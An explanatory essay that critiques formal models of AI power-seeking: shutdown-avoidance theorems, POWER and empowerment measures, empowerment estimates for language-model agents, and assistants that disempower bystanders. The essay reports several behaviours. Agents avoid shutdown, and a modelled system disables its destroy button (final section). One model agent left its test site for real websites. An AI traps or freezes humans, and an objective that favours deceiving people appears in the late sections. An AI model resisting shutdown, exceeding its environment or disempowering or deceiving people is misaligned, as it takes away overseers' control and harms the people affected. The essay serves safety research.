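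Krakovna and Kramar assume that rearranging rewards among unvisited states keeps a goal compatible with training, but this is not always true. Suppose that, during training, an agent always stayed in a room worth 1 per step and never opened a door. Staying is the best policy if the state behind the door is worth 0, but not if we move a reward of 100 there, so the rearranged goal does not fit the agent's behaviour. The assumption holds if the agent could not have reached the unvisited states from the training states, as when each level of a game is separate.

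The result also depends heavily on how rewards treat survival. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a single state where the agent stays for ever, starting on the next step. At γ = 0.9, with independent uniform rewards, the shares are:

| Range of rewards | When the agent gets the shutdown reward | Share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Once | 95% |
| −1 to 0 | Once | 5% |
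| Either | At every step | 50% |

Nearly all agents prefer to continue when every step brings positive reward and to stop when every step brings negative reward. This effect disappears in Turner and colleagues' model because an agent that has shut down keeps collecting the reward of the Off state.

Krakovna and Kramar's proof does not use a measure of power either, so redefining power cannot affect it. But a causal definition changes what the result means. Suppose that avoiding shutdown puts the agent in a fixed cycle of ten states, with no further choices. At γ = 0.95 all ten states qualify, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least 10 in 11 goals. Its empowerment in the cycle is zero, the same as after shutdown. It avoids shutdown for the rewards in the cycle and gains no control over what happens next. To conclude that an agent gains causal power by avoiding shutdown, we also need to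 know that the states it reaches offer choices that affect later states.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar's result still idealises the agent, but it assumes compatibility with training instead of optimality. The paper treats whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as a cost as an open empirical question. Tarsney argues more broadly that theorems relying on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment offer only limited support for instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, which concerns a wide range of goals and situations.

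### Control that an agent cannot find

A measure of power that assumes optimal behavior has a different problem, which is that it can credit you with power you don't seem to have. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery.

The earlier example of rare actions among an astronomical number makes the same point. Suppose the agent first goes left or right, and half of its actions lead each way. Going left leads to the state with two outcomes, which are equally easy to find. Going right leads to the state with three outcomes, two of which the agent will almost certainly never discover by trying actions at random.

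POWER counts all three outcomes on the right. Empowerment does too, because it is maximized by assigning probability one third to each of the two hidden actions and the remaining third to the common ones. Both measures therefore rank the right above the left, even for an agent that can produce only one outcome on the right.

Turner and colleagues repair POWER by adding a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. POWER relative to pol is the discounted average reward per step that this policy collects from the next step onwards. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER. For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, POWER at the starting state is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it knows about three of the five outcomes and 5/6 if it knows about all five. An agent can therefore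 gain power in this sense by learning, without moving to another state.

The corresponding repair for empowerment is effective empowerment, which Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* to train assistants. They calculate it from the agent's actual behaviour, using a future state sampled at a random time, as in the policy-based version of empowerment. Looking one step ahead, and averaging over agents with random goals, the two repairs give these results:

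| What the agent knows | POWER relative to pol: left, right | Effective empowerment: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 0.67, 0.75 | 1 bit, 1.585 bits |
| All but the two hidden actions | 0.67, 0.50 | 1 bit, 0 bits |
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 bit, almost 0 bits |

Both repairs reverse the ranking for an agent that has missed the hidden actions, which also makes the measure consistent with the agent's behaviour. An agent that picks the best of the three outcomes it knows goes left two-thirds of the time, while one that knows all five goes right three-fifths of the time. The theorem about behaviour still applies to the less informed agent if we compare only the options it knows, because it knows two on the left and one on the right.

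The last row shows that effective empowerment, unlike POWER relative to pol, counts influence even when it serves no purpose. An agent that acts at random on the left has 1 bit of effective empowerment, because its action determines the outcome. But it cannot steer towards the outcome it wants, so its POWER relative to pol is only 1/2.

Effective empowerment can also miss influence that does serve a purpose. If an agent has one fixed goal and always takes the same action in a given state, that action carries no information, so the agent's effective empowerment there is zero. Suppose an agent in Turner and colleagues' eight-state example always moves from C to D because D is worth more to it. It has 1 bit of empowerment in C but no effective empowerment. A more varied population of agents, or the same agent with varied tasks, would score higher.

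A middle course is to take the maximum over only the policies the agent has learned. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, which describes a state, from effective empowerment, which describes a set of policies followed from that state. They estimate potential empowerment from the skills an agent can already carry out, which gives a lower bound. The two hidden outcomes would not count for an agent that has never learned to reach them.

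These repairs weaken the theorem about power. Because the scores depend on more than the option set, the copy condition guarantees the ranking only if it holds among the options that the agent knows or uses.

### Does effective empowerment bound reward?

Myers and colleagues offer a different link between causal influence and goals. Their theorem relates effective empowerment, E, to the average value, J, that an agent obtains across many goals:

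√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here e is about 2.718, and E is the discounted total of effective empowerment over time, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). β describes how rational the agent is: at β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows the agent becomes more likely to choose the most valuable action. Rearranged, the theorem gives J ≥ (e/β)√E, so more effective empowerment would guarantee a higher average reward.

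The theorem has four assumptions:

- The agent's reward function is a random draw from a uniform distribution over a simplex, which here means that the states divide a fixed total of reward in every possible way with equal density, shifted so that the average is zero.
- The agent can reach every state from the starting state.
- The agent is Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × its value).
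- The horizon is long, with γ close enough to 1.

The proof begins with an argument that, over a long enough horizon, the future state depends only on the policy that the agent's goal produces, and no longer on the current state or action. An action can then carry no more information about the future than about the goal. Next, the proof shows that a Boltzmann-rational agent's actions reveal little about its goal unless some actions are worth much more than others. It then converts this limit into a bound involving average reward.

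The opening step can fail even when the agent can reach every state. One example is a fork where the agent's action leads permanently to one of two outcomes. Both are reachable from the start, and over random goals the agent is equally likely to choose either one. As γ approaches 1, E approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the left-hand side of the inequality approaches 0.83. Under Myers and colleagues' scaling, J cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at most 0.37β. The inequality therefore fails whenever β is below about 2.26, although the theorem is meant to cover every positive β. Irreversible forks like this one are the main subject of the power-seeking theorems.

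If the effects of the environment's past fade over time, as when an agent can always wander back to any state, the opening step works, but the quantity it bounds is no longer causal in the limit. The agent's goal affects both its present action and where it spends its time in the distant future, so the two are correlated, even though an experimenter who set the action directly would not change the distant future. The same problem arises with the agent that turns left in one room and right in another, except that the common cause here is the goal instead of the room.

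The final step is also invalid as a general claim. Suppose one of two actions is worth 1 and the other 0, and the goal determines which is which, with equal probability. At β = 1, the agent chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time, and its choice carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal. This exceeds the step's bound of (0.73/e)², or 0.072. The argument does support the weaker claim that if the actions differ in value by at most Δ, one choice reveals at most (βΔ/e)² nats about the goal. An informative choice therefore shows that the actions differed in value, but not that the agent obtained a high reward on average.

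Even a sound version of the bound would show little about what agents seek. It would give a lower bound on reward, but effective empowerment would still not be necessary for reward. The agent that always moves from C to D gets everything it wants with no effective empowerment. The lower bound also falls as β rises, so the guarantee is weaker for more rational agents. Most importantly, the bound compares two totals for an agent's behaviour as a whole, whereas a claim about power-seeking has to compare the actions available in a state.

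### Measuring agents built on language models

Inspired by the bound, Song and colleagues hypothesize that effective empowerment is a proxy for an agent's general ability. They collected records of language models acting in games, on websites and with software tools, and compared the agents' estimated effective empowerment with their success. This evidence does not depend on the proof of the bound.

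Their estimator learns to match moments in a record with what came later. One scoring function takes the current text and is trained to pick out the true later text from texts taken from other runs. A second function does the same but also takes the agent's action as input. If the action makes the true future easier to pick out, it carries information about that future. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. The estimator does not use goals or rewards, although the researchers gave the agents varied goals to produce varied behaviour.

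The researchers checked the estimator in two games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly from the frequencies of actions and later states. In one, an agent on a five-by-five grid was shut in by fixed boxes, was shut in by boxes it could move, or had an open route. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with four disks and 81 possible positions. Across these settings, the rank correlation between the estimates and the directly calculated values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

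The absolute values are less reliable. In an appendix, the researchers report an average of 0.295 bits for the Tower of Hanoi by direct calculation, but an average estimate of only 0.025 bits when they described the positions in varied natural language. This gap seems inconsistent with the small errors they report for paraphrased positions in the main text.

Changes that made the agents more capable generally raised their effective empowerment. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered it from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Adding boxes or disks lowered effective empowerment relative to the theoretical maximum, and also lowered the agents' rewards. The gap between what an agent does and what it could do is large enough to measure even in small games.

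For their web experiments, Song and colleagues used WebArena, which contains working copies of popular kinds of website. In three of the four domains (a code-hosting site, a copy of Reddit and the administration pages of a shop), estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower success. The fourth domain, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, higher than for any of the five simpler measures they tried, such as the variety of pages visited.

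The choice of discounted reward matters. These are the figures for three of the models on the copy of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

OpenAI's o3 completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini but had slightly lower estimated empowerment. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high estimated empowerment but performed poorly. In about 40 per cent of its runs, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. This gave it plenty of influence over what it saw next but did not help with its tasks. All four models are old as of late 2026, so these results are more useful as a test of the measure than as a guide to current systems.

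In τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests with software tools, three Qwen2.5 models of increasing size scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits on airline requests, the same order as their rewards. On retail requests, where they completed only 3 to 7 per cent of tasks, the order of the scores was reversed. The smaller models made many different invalid tool calls and received different error messages in return, so their actions carried a lot of information about what came next. The random agent in the earlier table similarly had 1 bit of influence that did not help it achieve its goals.

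### High empowerment and power-seeking

One of Song and colleagues' experiments comes closer to power-seeking. They changed the shop's administration site so that the agent was no longer logged in automatically and had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative because it only approximates mutual information, which is never negative. The difference was clearest for passwords, at 0.154 against −0.112 bits, and was not statistically significant for usernames. Song and colleagues suggest that such measurements could help people notice when an agent gains access to restricted systems, without having to list every worrying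 action in advance.

This is a promising use, but showing that an action brings control does not show that the agent took it for the sake of control. The agents had to log in to complete their administrative tasks, and the standard instructions that the researchers reproduce even tell the agent which page lists the login details. An agent with no general tendency to seek control would still have had a good reason to log in. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power.

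The correlation with success has the same limitation. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with ten doors, each leading to a room with no way out, and each task requires it to enter a particular room. Three agents attempt every task equally often:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Effective empowerment in the hall | Empowerment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the right room | 100% | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
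| Always enters the first room | 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Enters a room at random | 10% | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

Across the first two agents alone, success and effective empowerment are perfectly correlated. Yet neither agent seeks empowerment, since each gives up all its options as soon as it acts. They correlate because a competent agent responds to its task, so different tasks lead it to different places. The third agent has as much effective empowerment as the competent one, but no competence.

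To find evidence that an agent seeks power, researchers would have to observe a single agent choosing between situations that offer it different amounts of control. In the login experiment, for example, they could add tasks that the agent can finish without logging in and count how often it logs in anyway.

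## Testing power over other agents

Much of the concern about power-seeking AI is that people would lose power, but the theorems compare only the options of a single agent. Other agents can appear in a Markov decision process as part of the environment, like the ghost in Pac-Man. The copy condition then compares what the player can do after each move, but not what the ghost can do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap and offer only their conjecture about agents gaining resources at others' expense.

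### One key or two

What we need is a relational quantity: the effect of one agent's choice on another agent's option set. Suppose agents A and B share an environment, and each state records the situation of both. Once we fix A's policy, B faces an ordinary Markov decision process and has its own option set. If A behaves differently, that option set may change. We can therefore compare an action by A with a default:

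Effect on B = B's empowerment after A's action − B's empowerment after the default

If the result is negative, A has disempowered B. The formula measures only what A does to B. A's power over B also includes effects that A could bring about but doesn't.

Suppose A and B are in a hall with two locked rooms and one key. If A takes the key, it settles in whichever room it prefers, and B is stuck in the hall. If A leaves the key, A stays in the hall and B enters one of the rooms at random. There are four possible final states, defined by where both agents end up. Suppose also that A is very patient and that its reward for each final state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

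For A, taking the key is worth the larger of two rewards, and leaving it is worth the average, m, of the other two. For a given m, leaving the key is better with probability m². This probability averages 7/24, as with the coin in the forest, so taking the key is optimal with probability 17/24, or about 0.71.

Now add a second key, so that B can enter a room whatever A does:

| | A's empowerment afterwards | B's empowerment afterwards | Probability that this is optimal for A |
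|---|---|---|---|
| One key, A takes it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 71% |
| One key, A leaves it | 0 bits | 1 bit | 29% |
| Two keys, A takes one | 1 bit | 1 bit | 67% |
| Two keys, A takes neither | 0 bits | 1 bit | 33% |

In both environments, A gains one bit by taking a key, but B loses a bit only in the environment with one key. The same holds for POWER. Under uniform rewards, B's POWER is 1/2 if it is stuck and 2/3 if it can choose a room. B therefore loses POWER only in the environment with one key, so the rivalry here comes from the environment rather than from the definition of power.

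This happens even when A's rewards depend only on where A itself ends up, so that A has no incentive to control where B goes. A then takes a key two-thirds of the time in both environments, and B still loses its bit if there is only one key. The probability of A taking a key is slightly higher, at 71 per cent, when A's rewards also depend on B's position, because A can choose the final state with certainty if B is stuck, whereas B's random choice of room would mix A's good outcomes with bad ones.

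The copy condition fails with one key, because no relabelling turns B's random choice into a sure outcome. But A could also choose its room at random, so Tarsney's permuted inclusion ranks taking the key above leaving it. That ranking guarantees only that at least half of agents take the key. If every agent values just one of the four final states, and each state is equally likely to be valued, exactly half of the agents leave the key for B.

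### Absolute power for everyone

Tarsney gives an example in which power is not rivalrous at all. A group of friends are ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each can bring about any possible order with certainty, so they all have absolute power at the same time.

Empowerment gives the same result. If two people are choosing among four pizzas and each would accept any suggestion from the other, each has 2 bits of empowerment. If one of them instead insists on a particular pizza, and a coin toss settles any disagreement, the other's empowerment falls to 0.81 bits. It falls even though the menu is the same, because other people's dispositions are part of each person's environment.

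Each friend's absolute power depends on the others not using theirs, because two people who insisted on different pizzas could not both succeed. We therefore can't measure how much a group controls by adding up its members' scores. The deferential pair have 2 bits each, but together they can only choose among four pizzas, which is also 2 bits.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent has the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal. The example with one key suggests that agents may often disempower others even when it isn't such a goal, because they need the same thing.

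### Competition in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used simulations to study how the power of a human and an AI might be related. They first trained the simulated human to act optimally for many different reward functions in a fixed environment. They then froze the human's policies and trained the AI to do as well as possible against each one. Freezing the policies reflects the idea that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed.

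The researchers calculated POWER for both agents at every combination of their positions. The AI's POWER is ordinary POWER in an environment that contains the human. The human keeps following policies that it learned before the AI became capable, so its POWER is closer to POWER relative to pol, the definition revised for agents that don't know their best policy.

The researchers drew the two agents' reward functions from a joint distribution, which let them choose how closely the agents' goals were related. If the goals are identical, both agents receive the same reward and have the same POWER everywhere. If the goals are independent, knowing one agent's rewards gives no information about the other's. On a three-by-three grid, independent goals produced a correlation of about −0.5 between the two agents' POWER, so positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The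 researchers then made the goals more alike by giving the agents identical rewards in a growing share of cases. The correlation in POWER reached zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2.

Harris and simonsdsuo next used a maze with 31 open cells and kept the goals independent. In one version the agents could occupy the same cell and pass through each other. In the other they could not, so each could block the other's way. The correlations between their POWER were:

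| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents because both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, which gave them a shared reason to keep apart. But it increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most POWER when it was two steps away from being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had much less POWER in the two cells where this could happen. The advantage of trapping the human appeared quite suddenly, somewhere above γ = 0.9.

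The correlations in the first column are negative even though the agents can pass through each other and so can't get in each other's way. This happens because each agent's reward depends on both positions, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, neither agent's POWER would vary with the other's position, and the correlation across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. It would also be zero if we measured each agent's empowerment over its own position. Here the rivalry does come from the definition, or at least from the choice of what the rewards depend on.

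The trap in the corridor is different because it physically limits what the human can do. A person shut into two cells has only two places to settle, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If the person were free to move through the maze, with the AI occupying one cell, there could be up to 30 places to settle, or 4.9 bits. A causal measure would therefore show this loss.

These results show which positions are valuable, but POWER can fail to predict where agents go. The human in the model also never adapts to the AI, which probably makes it easier to exploit than a real person.

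### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system that seeks power for other people rather than itself might seem to avoid the problem. In the example with one key, an agent maximising B's empowerment would leave the key for B.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes assistants of this kind. Myers and colleagues trained them to increase a simulated human's effective empowerment, without telling them what the human wanted or having them infer it. The assistants helped the human in a grid with obstacles, where the method did better than earlier ones, and in Overcooked, a game in which players cooperate in a kitchen. These results are evidence that an assistant can help someone by increasing the effect of that person's actions, but they don't show how this affects other people, because both tests involved only one assistant and one human.

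Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to grids in which an assistant tries to increase a user's empowerment. The user and the bystander each get a reward for reaching a goal, and both can stand on the goal square at once, so one can succeed without the other failing. The assistant doesn't know where the goals are. It estimates the user's empowerment by simulating what would happen if the user acted at random.

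In one grid, the assistant pushed a box into a position that gave the user more room but trapped the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, since its objective gave it no reason to. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do so increasingly often. This probably helped for much the same reason that a stuck B helped A. The user and the bystander could not pass through each other, so a bystander who stays still interferes less with the effects of the user's actions.

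The bystander lost empowerment in all four example grids. This happened with all four objectives that Yang and colleagues tried, including a simple count of the states the user could reach. It also happened when the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. That assistant was less useful to the user but harmed the bystander about as much.

The researchers then created 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and goals, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same and the assistant's objective ignores goals, so it faced nearly the same problem each time. The result shows that the harm doesn't depend on a conflict between the two people's goals, but not that 96 per cent of environments would produce it. Yang and colleagues designed their layouts by hand, and they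 note that the effect requires a bottleneck, here a hallway that only one of the agents can pass through at a time. In the four exceptions the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost out, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also received more reward, but the user, whom the assistant was supposed to serve, received less.

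In a sum, a bit also has the same value whoever has it. If two people need a key and there is only one, giving it to either produces a total of 1 bit. And if an assistant can give one person 10 bits by taking away another person's only bit, doing so raises the sum by 9 bits.

### Protecting a person's last choice

Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to resist such trades. They first calculate each person's power, I, with the goal-counting measure described earlier, and then combine the results:

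P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum covers everyone affected, and ξ sets how strongly the objective favours those with little power. As a person's power grows, their term shrinks towards zero, so further gains to someone who is already powerful hardly matter. With two people and ξ = 1:

| Power of the two people | Simple sum | P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 1 bit | 2 | 0 |
| 0 bits and 2 bits | 2 | −0.32 |
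| 0 bits and 10 bits | 10 | −0.001 |

If one person loses their only bit of power, P cannot return to 0, however much power the other gains. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for one person's loss of that bit, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

At ξ = 1, the value chosen in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the objective protects a person's power from being traded for gains to one other person, but not to two. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, which gives P = −0.58. If one of them drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits, P increases to −0.32, so maximizing P favours the change. To protect each person against gains to a million others, ξ would need to be about 20. The objective would then depend almost entirely on the power of whoever has the least.

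The 2025 paper also includes a small experiment in which a robot and a human shared a grid, and a locked door stood between the human and a goal the robot didn't know. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but with only one human, the experiment didn't test the part of the objective that balances one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham also say they have not yet studied how people influence each other's power.

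Heitzig and Potham predict several side effects, some of which would leave people with less control than the objective implies. An AI system that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. The objective measures only human power, so it gives the system no direct reason to avoid this. They note that this may not be a problem if people also become more powerful. By the formula at the start of this section, the system's effect on people would then be positive, but its power over them could still grow, because it could do more to reduce their options later.

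The system might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave. In some situations, people who correctly predict each other's behaviour all get bad results. If false expectations would help them achieve more of their goals, the objective would favour deceiving them.

Another prediction concerns shutdown. Heitzig and Potham analyse a system with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. A working destroy button gives people one more option, but pressing it permanently ends the system's help with everything else. Heitzig and Potham find that the system will usually disable the destroy button. It will usually leave the pause button working, unless it expects people to press one of the buttons too often or its help makes too large a difference to their power. A more useful system has more reason to disable both buttons.
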